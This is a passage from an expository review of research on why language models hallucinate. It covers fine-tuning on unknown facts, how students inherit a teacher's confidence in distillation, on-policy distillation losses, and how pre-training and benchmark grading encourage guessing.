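Filtering training answers to keep only the facts the base model always gets right discards the most useful examples. But removing only Unknown facts is too lax for long training, because WeaklyKnown facts also lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, from 95.0% to 73.5%. The best cut-off in this experiment lies between MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown, and finding it requires questioning the model repeatedly about each fact, because one answer is not enough to distinguish the two categories. With early stopping, the unfiltered natural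 mixture did as well as MaybeKnown facts alone, so filtering helped only in longer training.

### Which questions suffer most

It is hard to be sure which real facts appeared in a model's pre-training data, so Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026) invented 3,000 people for *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, on biographies of 2,000 of these people. They used half of the 2,000 for the known facts in fine-tuning and the other half for the test questions. The unknown facts came from the remaining 1,000 people, who were new to the model.

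The baseline student learned from known facts of all four types. In each variant, Dang and colleagues replaced every fact of one type with unknown ones. Accuracy on that type fell by more than half, from 44% to 18% for universities, for example. The three types that kept their known facts lost only about 3% of their accuracy on average, while a separate set of real Wikidata questions lost about 18%. Known examples of a type therefore seem to preserve accuracy on that type.

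Dang and colleagues examined this protection by varying the share of unknown facts within a type. When the type's known examples stayed in the training set, accuracy fell slowly until unknown facts dominated. When they removed those examples, a few unknown facts were enough to cause a severe loss. They conclude that a type made up wholly of unknown facts is more dangerous than a high share of unknown facts overall. But removing the known examples also takes away the student's practice at recalling that type of fact, which weakens the comparison.

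Dang and colleagues also tested tasks that require recalling a fact and then reasoning from it, such as working out the tenth anniversary of someone's death. When the training examples for this task used unknown people, accuracy on it fell from 68% to 9%. Across all such tasks, the damage spread more to plain factual questions than to other reasoning tasks. They suspected that shared wording was responsible, and wrote variants of each task to separate wording from meaning. For the question of whether a person's birth year is odd, one variant changed "odd" to "even", and another asked the original question in quite different words.

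| Test task compared with the training task | Average fall in accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Same task | 25.6 |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8 |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 16.6 |
| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7 |
| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9 |

This pattern is hard to explain if new facts simply overwrite old ones. The reworded question about an odd birth year still requires knowing the birth year. If training had erased it, performance should have dropped about equally on both wordings.

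### Whether the student loses the fact or stops looking it up

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, by Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), proposes a way that a model could still store a fact but fail to produce it. The mechanism involves attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. When asked for a person's occupation, a model can use the name, which leads to the stored fact, or rely on the words of the question, which suggest common occupations such as actor.

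Ghosal and colleagues analysed this choice in a model with a single layer. Let $s$ be the name, $p$ the question and $a$ the right answer. Each token $t$ has a vector $\phi(t)$, and a matrix $W_V$ turns the tokens the model attends to into scores for the next token. The strength with which the name points to the answer is

$$S = \phi(a)^\top W_V\, \phi(s)$$

Training on the fact changes attention in proportion to $s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}}$, where

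$$s_{\text{rel}} = (\phi(a) - f)^\top W_V\, \phi(s)$$

and $f$ is the model's current set of probabilities for the answer. This quantity measures how far more attention to the name would move the prediction towards the right answer, and $p_{\text{rel}}$ is the same measure for the question. If the model knows the fact well, $S$ is large and training tends to shift attention towards the name. If it knows the fact poorly, the question may be the better clue, and attention shifts away from the name. Because everyone who asks about an occupation uses the same question words, the shift applies to every other person too. Their facts remain in $W_V$, but the model makes less use of them. The weakly stored facts are the first to drop out of its answers.

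On this account, fine-tuning on a fact the model has already seen can still do harm if the fact is rare. In a simulation where the model had seen every fact in pre-training, fine-tuning on the most frequent facts gave accuracy about 10 points higher than fine-tuning on the rarest. Ghosal and colleagues then ran a controlled test on Llama 2 7B. They split questions with the answer USA, soccer or actor by the popularity of the subject, and fine-tuned one model on each set. One model learned that Chrysler is in the USA, for example, while the other learned that a place called Robinson is. The test questions all had other answers, so repeating a training answer did not help. The model trained on popular subjects scored 44.5%, and the one trained on less popular subjects scored 37.4%. The lower-scoring model also paid less attention to the subject's name, as the theory predicts. Both beat the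 20.1% that the base model scored without fine-tuning, so in this test the little-known facts reduced the benefit of fine-tuning but did not eliminate it.

Dang and colleagues also found that attention to people's names fell as the share of unknown facts rose. When they penalised changes in the attention layers' output during training, students lost less accuracy on the affected type, which suggests that the shift is part of the cause. They then tried to reverse the shift. They trained a student on unknown facts of all four types, then on a final batch of known facts that made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy was close to that of a student trained only on known facts, and well above that of a student that saw the same examples in mixed order. Accuracy largely recovered even on a type missing from the final batch. The people in the test never appeared in that batch, so the student could not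 have relearned their details from it, and much of what it seemed to have lost must still have been in the weights.

An experiment with a much smaller model suggests the opposite. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 44 million parameters from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people. Its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, while its attention patterns barely changed. They attribute the collapse to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and appear to store associations. A small network with no attention showed the same collapse when it learned new pairs of names and attributes. The results may disagree because Zucchet and colleagues used biographies throughout, whereas the other students had to adapt to a question-and-answer format,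 and much of that adaptation may happen in attention.

Zucchet and colleagues also found that the model began to hallucinate before any fine-tuning. They compared its loss on people it had never seen with the loss of an ideal model that predicts answers only from how common each one is. If 50 universities were equally common, for example, the ideal loss would be ln 50, or 3.9, while a model that put 90% of its probability on one of them at random would average about 6.1. The model's loss matched the ideal at first, but rose above it as soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, because it also began to give unseen people specific attributes with unwarranted confidence. It was still less confident about them than about people it had seen. Fine-tuning on new people therefore starts from wrong answers that the model must unlearn, and Zucchet and colleagues argue that old knowledge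 degrades during this unlearning.

Fine-tuning on people who had already appeared in the model's training data, but rarely, caused no such collapse. It raised recall of their details from about 50% to nearly 70%. The apparent conflict with Ghosal and colleagues, who found little-known facts harmful even when the model had been trained on them before, probably comes from how well the facts had been learned. A model that recalls half of a group's details has learned them about as well as PaLM 2-S had learned its MaybeKnown facts, which made the best training set. The less popular half of a real question set probably contains many facts that the model cannot produce at all.

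### Whether early stopping prevents the damage

Gekhman and colleagues recommend early stopping instead of a fixed number of training passes. In their experiment, even the student trained only on Unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions when training was stopped early.

In other studies the harm came sooner. Dang and colleagues' student models lost 52% of their accuracy on the affected type after one pass, about the same after three and five, and 49% after twenty. Meanwhile, the share of unknown training questions a student could answer rose from about half after three passes to more than 95% after twenty. This extra learning did no further damage, which does not fit the linear relationship in PaLM 2-S. In Zucchet and colleagues' model, the collapse came before the student had learned much about the new people. Training on unknown facts can apparently do harm early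 on, whether or not the model learns them.

Model size does not seem to explain the difference. With one pass at a lower learning rate, Dang and colleagues saw even larger losses, 81% in a model with 8 billion parameters and 74% in one with 32 billion. Their invented facts may have been unusually fragile, since the model had learned them in a short extra round of training. When they repeated the main experiment with real Wikidata facts, the loss on the affected type was 37%.

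Including previously learned facts in the fine-tuning data only partly prevents the damage. When Zucchet and colleagues added biographies of the original people, the model had lost less knowledge about them by the end of training, but the initial drop remained. Ghosal and colleagues chose the stopping point, learning rate and other settings separately for every model and dataset, and training on little-known facts still gave worse results. On history questions from MMLU, Llama 2 7B scored 61.4% after training on the better-known half of the questions, 58.8% after training on all of them and 55.6% after training on the lesser-known half.

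Early stopping also requires a score that falls when the student starts to lose facts. If the student is trained on short questions, accuracy on similar questions is enough. But a general assistant learns many tasks at once, and Gekhman and colleagues point out that each may have a different best stopping point. Developers may also have reasons to keep training. With InstructGPT, for example, people preferred the answers that came from longer training.

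Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with answers a few words long, where most of the target is the fact itself, whereas a paragraph also contains many words that the student would have written anyway. Becker and colleagues tested longer answers by varying the share of known claims in rewritten OASST1 targets while keeping the prompts and the number of examples fixed. Evidence supported 52% of the claims in the student's biographies when the targets contained only known claims, and 40% when they contained equal numbers of known and unknown claims. The effect extends to ordinary instruction data, but this measure counts all false claims alike, including those about people the base model never knew.

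## The view that the student copies the teacher's confidence

A fine-tuning answer conveys confidence as well as facts. Someone who has just looked up a birth year writes it down without "probably" and without stopping to check. A student trained on such answers may write just as confidently about people whose birth years it never learned. The confidence is probably easier to learn than the facts, because it recurs in nearly every answer while a given fact may appear only once. If this view is right, fine-tuning can make a student sound surer without making it more accurate. The harm should also depend on what information the author could see while writing, so it could arise even if the author and student are the same model.

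Goldberg's argument about guessing concerned whether the student answers at all. The confidence of its wording also matters, because words such as "perhaps" warn the reader and, when a model works through a problem in writing, can change the answer it reaches.

### What raters saw and what factual tests showed

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on ChatGPT answers, most of them from conversations users posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

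However, training on ChatGPT's answers lowered LLaMA's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of short questions about facts in Wikipedia. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 17% to 10% and the 13-billion-parameter version from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 99% after training on 20 million tokens, and was 98% with more data. A second set of ChatGPT's answers also scored 98%. Asked how one family of learning algorithms improves on another, a student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong, whereas ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

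The confident tone may not have caused the fall in accuracy. The students were trained on conversations and then tested on short questions, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect that this change of format caused some of the fall. When they trained students on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, written by the same better-informed teacher, ChatGPT, accuracy rose to 22% and 27%. Copying a confident author therefore does not always make a student less accurate, at least on questions like those in its training data.

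A later experiment with a much smaller student found a similar split between manner and accuracy. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model that learned how to summarise articles from a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. The student picked up the teacher's specificity and its ability to identify the main point. It still tended to fabricate when the article was short, perhaps because a short article gives a writer less to be specific about. Because the student was summarising a text it had been given, these errors are only indirect evidence about recall from memory.

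ChatGPT and LLaMA differed in knowledge, skill and manner, so isolating the effect of manner requires a teacher no more capable than the student.

### One model with and without the solution

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) used self-distillation, in which the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt also contained privileged information, such as a worked solution, that the student will not have when it is used.

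Kim and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model, on 100 mathematics problems that it solved in between one-eighth and one-half of its attempts. They varied what else the prompt contained and counted uses of ten words that often mark uncertainty in such models' working, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". The last column of the table gives this count divided by the length of the answer.

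| Added to the prompt | Correct (%) | Length (tokens) | Uncertainty words per answer | Per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A correct solution without its working | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution with its working | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

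When the model could see the full solution, its answers became about seven times shorter, and uncertainty words within them about three times rarer. This is reasonable for a model that can see the solution, but it causes trouble when a model that can't see it learns to write the same way. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct answers written without help, and another on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view. They tested both on three sets of American competition problems and on MATH500, a broader set of mathematics problems.

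| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | MATH500 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Answers written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Answers written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

The model wrote all the targets itself, and they were all correct, so neither false targets nor a stronger author can explain the fall. Kim and colleagues conclude that the guided answers taught the model to reason as if it already had the solution. A student without the solution still has to search for it and notice when an approach is failing.

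A rival explanation is that the student learned to stop working too early, since the guided targets averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unguided ones about 12,000. Kim and colleagues tested the role of the uncertainty words directly by penalising them, even in correct answers, during GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a problem and, in this case, rewards those with the correct result. Accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. This is good evidence that discouraging the words does harm, but the answers also became shorter, so the test does not fully separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of doing less work.

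These experiments measured reasoning accuracy in mathematics, not false factual claims. A model that writes "wait" halfway through a proof can go back and find its mistake. Going back may also help it recall a fact it learned but failed to produce, but it cannot supply a birth year the model never learned. In that case, expressing doubt is useful only if it leads the model to warn the reader or abstain.

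### How on-policy distillation works

Fine-tuning on the guided answers was off-policy because the student trained on text it had not written in its role as the student. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Robert and Qader (2026) describe the procedure in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the self-distilled version of the method.

1. The student receives a problem and writes an answer, one token at a time.
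2. The teacher receives the problem, the privileged information and the student's answer. It writes nothing. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next, about 150,000 of them for Alibaba's Qwen3 models.
3. The student gives its own probabilities at the same positions, without the privileged information.
4. A loss function measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities at each position and averages it over the answer.
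5. Training adjusts the student's weights to narrow the gap. The student then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives different results depending on which model comes first. With $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ for the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $v$, the forward and reverse versions are

$$D_F = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)} \qquad\qquad D_R = \sum_v p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

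Forward KL is large when the student assigns low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher, so training to minimize it pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write. Reverse KL is large when the student assigns high probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher. Minimizing it pushes the student to drop such tokens, and the student often ends up concentrating on one of the teacher's likely continuations.

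The choice has a large effect on facts. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, give the gradients with respect to $z_v$, the raw score from which the student computes the probability of token $v$:

$$\frac{\partial D_F}{\partial z_v} = p_S(v) - p_T(v) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial D_R}{\partial z_v} = p_S(v)\left(\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)} - D_R\right)$$

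Suppose there are only two possible birth years. The teacher assigns the right one a probability of 90%, and the student assigns it 0.1%. Forward KL pushes the right year's score up with a gradient of size 0.899. Under reverse KL the size is 0.009, about a hundred times smaller, because the formula multiplies the gradient by the student's probability for that year. Reverse KL therefore does little to teach the right year to a student that assigns it almost no probability.

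Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested this with invented facts. Each fact was a table that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model could only memorise it. Four small models learned 20 tables, and a teacher version of each learned five more. After on-policy distillation with reverse KL, the students correctly answered an average of 13% of questions about the new tables. Other teachers knew no extra tables but had learned a new way to combine results from the old ones. Their students solved 79% of problems whose structure they had never seen, compared with under 1% for students whose teachers had learned nothing new. Switching to forward KL restored much of the transfer of facts. With real questions and reverse KL, accuracy in competition mathematics rose by about 6.5 points, but recall of recent facts did not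 improve.

In these experiments, the student learned the teacher's methods but little of its knowledge. If a confident manner transfers as readily as a reasoning skill, the student could sound as confident as the teacher without having the knowledge to justify it, which is the risk in this view. Learning few new facts may also have a benefit, because it should limit any damage that memorising them does to old ones. Tang and Yang tested neither possibility.

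### Whether the student's own text removes the mismatch

After a wrong guess, a student trained with SFT tends to continue as if the guess were true. On-policy training addresses this weakness because the teacher also scores what the student writes after the guess. But the student still chooses each token without the information the teacher has.

In Kim and colleagues' on-policy runs with SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), giving the teacher the full solution again did harm. With a fixed teacher, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, whereas GRPO raised it slightly on both. Removing the working from the teacher's copy of the solution only reduced the drop. Letting the teacher change along with the student made the results worse, because the student's growing confidence carried over to the teacher.

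Robert and Qader trace the effect to the signal that each token receives. Citing work by Shen and colleagues, they describe it as the pointwise mutual information between the token and the solution:

$$\log\frac{p(v \mid x, r, y_{<t})}{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $r$ the solution and $y_{<t}$ the student's answer so far. The value is positive for tokens that the solution makes more likely. If the model would write "wait" with probability 0.2 without the solution but 0.01 with it, the value is ln(0.01/0.2), or about −3. Training then discourages "wait" at a point where a student without the solution may have good reason to pause.

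This seems to conflict with a theorem of Hossain and colleagues, but both results can hold if they concern different tokens. In the theorem, the best student averages the teacher's predictions over all the solutions the teacher might have seen. That average is at least as spread out as the teacher's predictions are on average, so distillation should make the student less certain. But a teacher that has seen a solution rarely writes "wait", whichever solution it saw, so the average also gives "wait" a low probability. The solutions differ in which step comes next, so the average is spread out there. The student can therefore write without expressing doubt even when its probabilities are spread over many next steps, like the student in the birth-year example that always wrote "She was born in" and then picked one of ten years.

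The birth-year example also shows why scoring one token at a time does little to teach abstention. Suppose the teacher knows the year. It says "I don't know" 1% of the time, gives each of the nine wrong years 0.01%, and puts the rest on the right one. The student cannot tell the ten years apart. If training minimised reverse KL over whole answers, the best student would follow

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_h P(h \mid x)\,\log p_T(y \mid x, h)\Big)$$

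where $h$ is the hidden year. The logarithm punishes any answer that the teacher would usually consider almost impossible, and for a student without the fact, that includes every specific year.

| Loss | How often the best student says "I don't know" |
| --- | --- |
| Forward KL | 1% |
| Reverse KL, one token at a time | 1% |
| Reverse KL over whole answers | 80% |

The token-by-token student rarely abstains because it matches the teacher's opening word separately from the year. The teacher starts to give a year 99% of the time, regardless of which year is right, so the student does too. The penalty for a wrong year comes later, and standard on-policy distillation treats the text already written as fixed, so the penalty doesn't affect the student's decision to answer. The 80% figure is for an ideal student and depends on the teacher sometimes abstaining, because no version of the loss would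 teach the student to abstain if the teacher never did.

Measurements on mathematics confirm that the teacher's advantage is concentrated in cases where the student cannot imitate it. Hossain and colleagues' informed teacher corrected about twice as many of a small model's failed attempts as the student did alone, but it was only slightly ahead on attempts that had ended correctly, at 99% against 95%. Yet about 70% of the attempts used in standard training never reached a correct answer. The benefit of this training shrank from 3.1 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.1 for one with 8 billion. When they trained mainly on attempts that had reached the right answer, the student gained between 3.2 and 3.8 points at every size.

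It is also unclear how much of any gain comes from the solution, because seeing it can help a teacher solve a problem without making the teacher a reliable judge of the student's work. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, gave Qwen3 models worked solutions and tested them as teachers. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 59% of a set of hard problems with the solution and none without it. But when they showed models of three sizes a partial answer containing a mistake and asked whether it was correct so far, the models caught only 13% to 26% of the mistakes, even with the solution.

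Qiu and Agarwal then trained students with and without a solution in the teacher's prompt. The largest gains came when the teacher, but not the student, used Qwen3's thinking mode, which adds a long stretch of working before the answer. After 100 training steps, students whose teachers saw only the problem were ahead by 15 points at 4 billion parameters and 9 points at 8 billion. The students seem to have benefited mainly from the teacher's way of working.

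Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion and measured how often a student's answers contained the word "wait", a sign of hesitation. Before training, 32% of answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with thinking mode off contained the word. The share rose to 47% after training with a thinking teacher and fell to 18% with a non-thinking one, although both teachers saw the full solution. A student can therefore learn hesitation as well as confidence from its teacher.

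Li and colleagues' results also complicate the link between confidence and short answers. When teacher and student both used thinking mode, accuracy fell by 2.8 points after self-distillation but answers grew 18% longer, whereas answers in Kim and colleagues' experiments became shorter. The training setups differed in that Li and colleagues used forward KL on attempts of at most 1,024 tokens, while Kim and colleagues used reverse KL.

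A terse, confident manner is also not always harmful. On chemistry questions, SDPO made answers shorter and more accurate than GRPO did. Kim and colleagues note that these questions came in only six main types, which the training and test sets shared, while their mathematics models trained on about 14,000 varied problems and were tested on unfamiliar ones. When they trained on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, SDPO quickly raised the score on those problems and made answers up to eight times shorter. Performance on new problems suffered most when the training set was smallest. Leaving out expressions of doubt apparently does little harm on questions like those the student trained on, but much more on unfamiliar ones.

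### Limiting what the teacher reveals

Robert and Qader draw a rule from robotics about privileged information, which only the teacher has. Training with it is safe if the student can reconstruct it from the inputs it will have in use, and harmful if the student has to assume it. For example, a self-driving car can learn from a teacher that knows the exact positions of everything on the road, because the car can work out those positions from its camera. The remedies Robert and Qader review either change what the teacher sees or limit how closely the student follows the teacher.

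| Remedy | How it works | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial solution | Training starts from the predictions of a teacher that saw only the first half of the working, and adds 60% of the change that seeing the full solution makes to them | Over 20% fewer cases of the student taking a shortcut that relies on the hidden solution |
| Purified signal | A second teacher sees the solution without the problem, and training removes what that teacher would predict anyway | The student's use of uncertainty words stays stable |
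| Rubric | The teacher sees the criteria for a good answer instead of a solution | Varied solutions survive, but accuracy gains are small |
| Error-aligned critique | A critic model keeps the student's correct steps and rewrites only the wrong ones | 5.3 points better than showing the teacher the solution |
| Trust by token | The student ignores the teacher where the two disagree too strongly | Better than both GRPO and SDPO |

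Qiu and Agarwal tested the purified signal in longer training. After 100 steps, Qwen3 models trained with it scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting accuracy, while those trained with the standard method scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below. This is evidence that a solution can help a student if training filters out the part that only someone with the solution could use.

Showing the teacher only the final answer seems to be a poor choice. Robert and Qader report an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which a strong model taught a weaker one, which was then tested on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. The student scored 59.5 when the teacher had seen the final answer, 63.0 when the teacher had seen nothing extra, and 71.3 when the teacher had seen hints about the steps. Robert and Qader warn that the literature only partly supports their ranking of the kinds of privileged information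 a teacher can be given, and that most of these studies are recent and use small models from a single family.

The rule leaves few options for factual questions. A student may be able to work out the next step of a proof from a hint, but it cannot work out an arbitrary birth year, so no intermediate hint would make the year safe to copy. The trainer can only remove the fact from the target or have the teacher abstain.

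### Evidence on factual errors

A search found no direct test of whether on-policy distillation changes the rate of false factual claims. Tang and Yang came closest, but they measured correct recall without separating false answers from refusals, so a student with 13% recall might have answered every other question wrongly or declined them all.

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, describe hallucination in distilled students, but they had deliberately made the teachers hard to learn from to protect commercial models from copying. They tuned each teacher with rewards for solving tasks, staying close to its original behaviour and writing text to which a small model would assign low probability. A tuned Gemma 3 teacher with 12 billion parameters still answered 79% of a set of common-sense questions correctly, but the accuracy of its 4-billion-parameter student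 fell from 69% to 28%.

Zhan and colleagues then examined questions that the students had answered correctly before distillation but got wrong afterwards. On knowledge questions, the students often wrote fluent, confident falsehoods. The right answer often still appeared among sixteen samples even though the majority was wrong, which suggests that the students had not lost the fact entirely. Zhan and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning had taught the teachers to guess, and that distillation passed this overconfidence on to the students. Testing this would require comparing students of teachers that had learned to guess with students of otherwise similar teachers that had not.

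Some of the same students failed in the opposite way on reasoning tasks. They reached a correct intermediate answer, wrote something like "wait, let me verify", and then switched to a wrong one. When the original teacher continued from the same point, it kept the correct answer 89% to 95% of the time. Doubt helps only if the model can tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so training a student to write more uncertainty words would not by itself make it more reliable.

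Students of ordinary, untuned teachers did better. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, on-policy distillation with reverse KL raised Qwen3-1.7B from 30% to 46% and Gemma-3-4B from 34% to 39%. These gains are evidence against any claim that distillation generally ruins performance on knowledge questions, but they are little help in judging confidence, because a wrong guess on the exam scores no lower than a blank.

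The untuned teachers still did not reliably distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Zhan and colleagues compared the distillation loss on correct and incorrect answers that a student had written to the same question. With Qwen3 teachers, the incorrect answer had the lower loss for 60% to 66% of questions in SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The rate was highest for the largest teacher, which had 32 billion parameters.

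## The view that pre-training and scoring are the main causes

Base models can make things up before anyone fine-tunes them, as Zucchet and colleagues saw in their small model, so the fine-tuning answers discussed so far can't be the only cause of hallucination. The tests that developers use to compare finished models also usually give zero for both a wrong answer and a blank. If these two facts account for most hallucination, it matters little whether a human expert, a stronger model or the model itself wrote the fine-tuning answers.

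*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view, with a theorem about pre-training and a simpler argument about incentives. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) adds an experiment on four commercial models.

### Why a model trained on true text states falsehoods

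Pre-training text contains errors, and a model will copy some of them. Kalai and colleagues set this cause aside by assuming text with no errors at all, then prove that a model fitted to it should still produce falsehoods. They do this by comparing two tasks, generating a statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. The judging test is half true statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half false ones, picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test. It counts as calling a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible falsehoods. The theorem is

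$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the "is it valid" test, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, compares the total probability that the model assigns to the statements above the threshold with their total probability in the training text.

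The proof treats the two kinds of mistake separately. A false statement above the threshold makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is more than twice as much. A true statement below the threshold is also misclassified on the test. When $\delta$ is small, the model and the training text put about the same total probability below the threshold. The true statements there are too few to account for much of the model's probability, so most of it goes to false ones.

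Suppose a model has learned 80% of the birthdays it will be asked about, and the training text always gives the date. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The table compares two ways of handling the 20% it hasn't learned.

| | Picks a date at random | Says "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice the error rate on the validity test | 20% | 20% |
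| Valid responses divided by false ones (2/364) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $\delta$ | 0 | 20% |
| Lowest rate of falsehoods the theorem allows | 19.5% | 0 |
| Actual rate of falsehoods | 19.9% | 0 |

Both models fail the validity test on the same items. The guesser gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects the right dates along with the wrong ones. The model that abstains avoids falsehoods only by having a large $\delta$, because it says "I don't know" where the training text gives a date. If $\delta$ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by a single factor would lower the loss, so pre-training tends to push $\delta$ toward zero. Kalai and colleagues treat a small $\delta$ as a weak form of calibration, but $\delta$ measures agreement with the training text, so a model that admits ignorance more often than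 that text does is miscalibrated by this measure.

The theorem therefore doesn't make hallucination unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain when uncertain.

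### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a base model will lack. The chance that the next item drawn from a source will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will never have seen about 20% of the birthdays it is asked for, and a calibrated base model should get at least that share wrong.

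The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is looser. For $N$ training examples and a share $\text{sr}$ of facts seen once, it is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - s(N)$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of false answers that any question has, and $s(N) = (6\ln N + 35)/\sqrt{N}$ is an allowance for chance. With a million examples $s(N)$ is about 12 percentage points, so a 20% share guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. With a hundred million it shrinks to 1.5 points and the guarantee rises to 18%. The bound also assumes facts with no pattern to them, such as birthdays. Country capitals appear so often that the bound predicts nothing about them, and models rarely get them wrong. Alpaca's mistake about Tanzania's capital must have had some other cause.

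References to books and articles are harder for this account to explain. Authors and publishers repeat them in many places, but models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The general theorem allows for this explanation, but the argument based on counting facts that appear only once in the training data does not.

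*Innovation* (2026) raises two further problems with the earlier Kalai–Vempala framework from which this work grew. That framework defines truth only by the source of the documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one. The framework's bound also weakens as the training text grows. *Innovation* instead ties hallucination to how far a model goes beyond its training data.

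Pre-training may also cause errors about facts that a model has learned. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models with descriptions of a scientist that fitted two people, plus a fact that ruled one of them out, and asked which was meant. A typical question describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as answers. Across 2,925 questions, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose wrongly between 2.5% and 37% of the time, often after correctly answering separate questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to some associations being far more frequent than others in pre-training text. Their mathematical model partly assumes that conclusion, because it treats the wording of the prompt as having no effect on which candidate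 a language model favours. The experiment shows that some false answers are not due to a missing fact, but it cannot show that pre-training alone causes them, because the models had also been fine-tuned.

### Why guessing survives later training

Hallucination persists even though developers train models a good deal after pre-training, partly to reduce it. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how benchmarks are graded. Under right-or-wrong grading, an answer with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Answering still has the higher expected score at 1%, so a model never raises its expected score by abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10 and might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

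OpenAI's models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to OpenAI, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy places o4-mini higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

In their 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and, as a simple safeguard, abstain if they judged their two answers inconsistent. The table gives percentages of all questions, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the published accuracy and net scores.

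| Model | Correct, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
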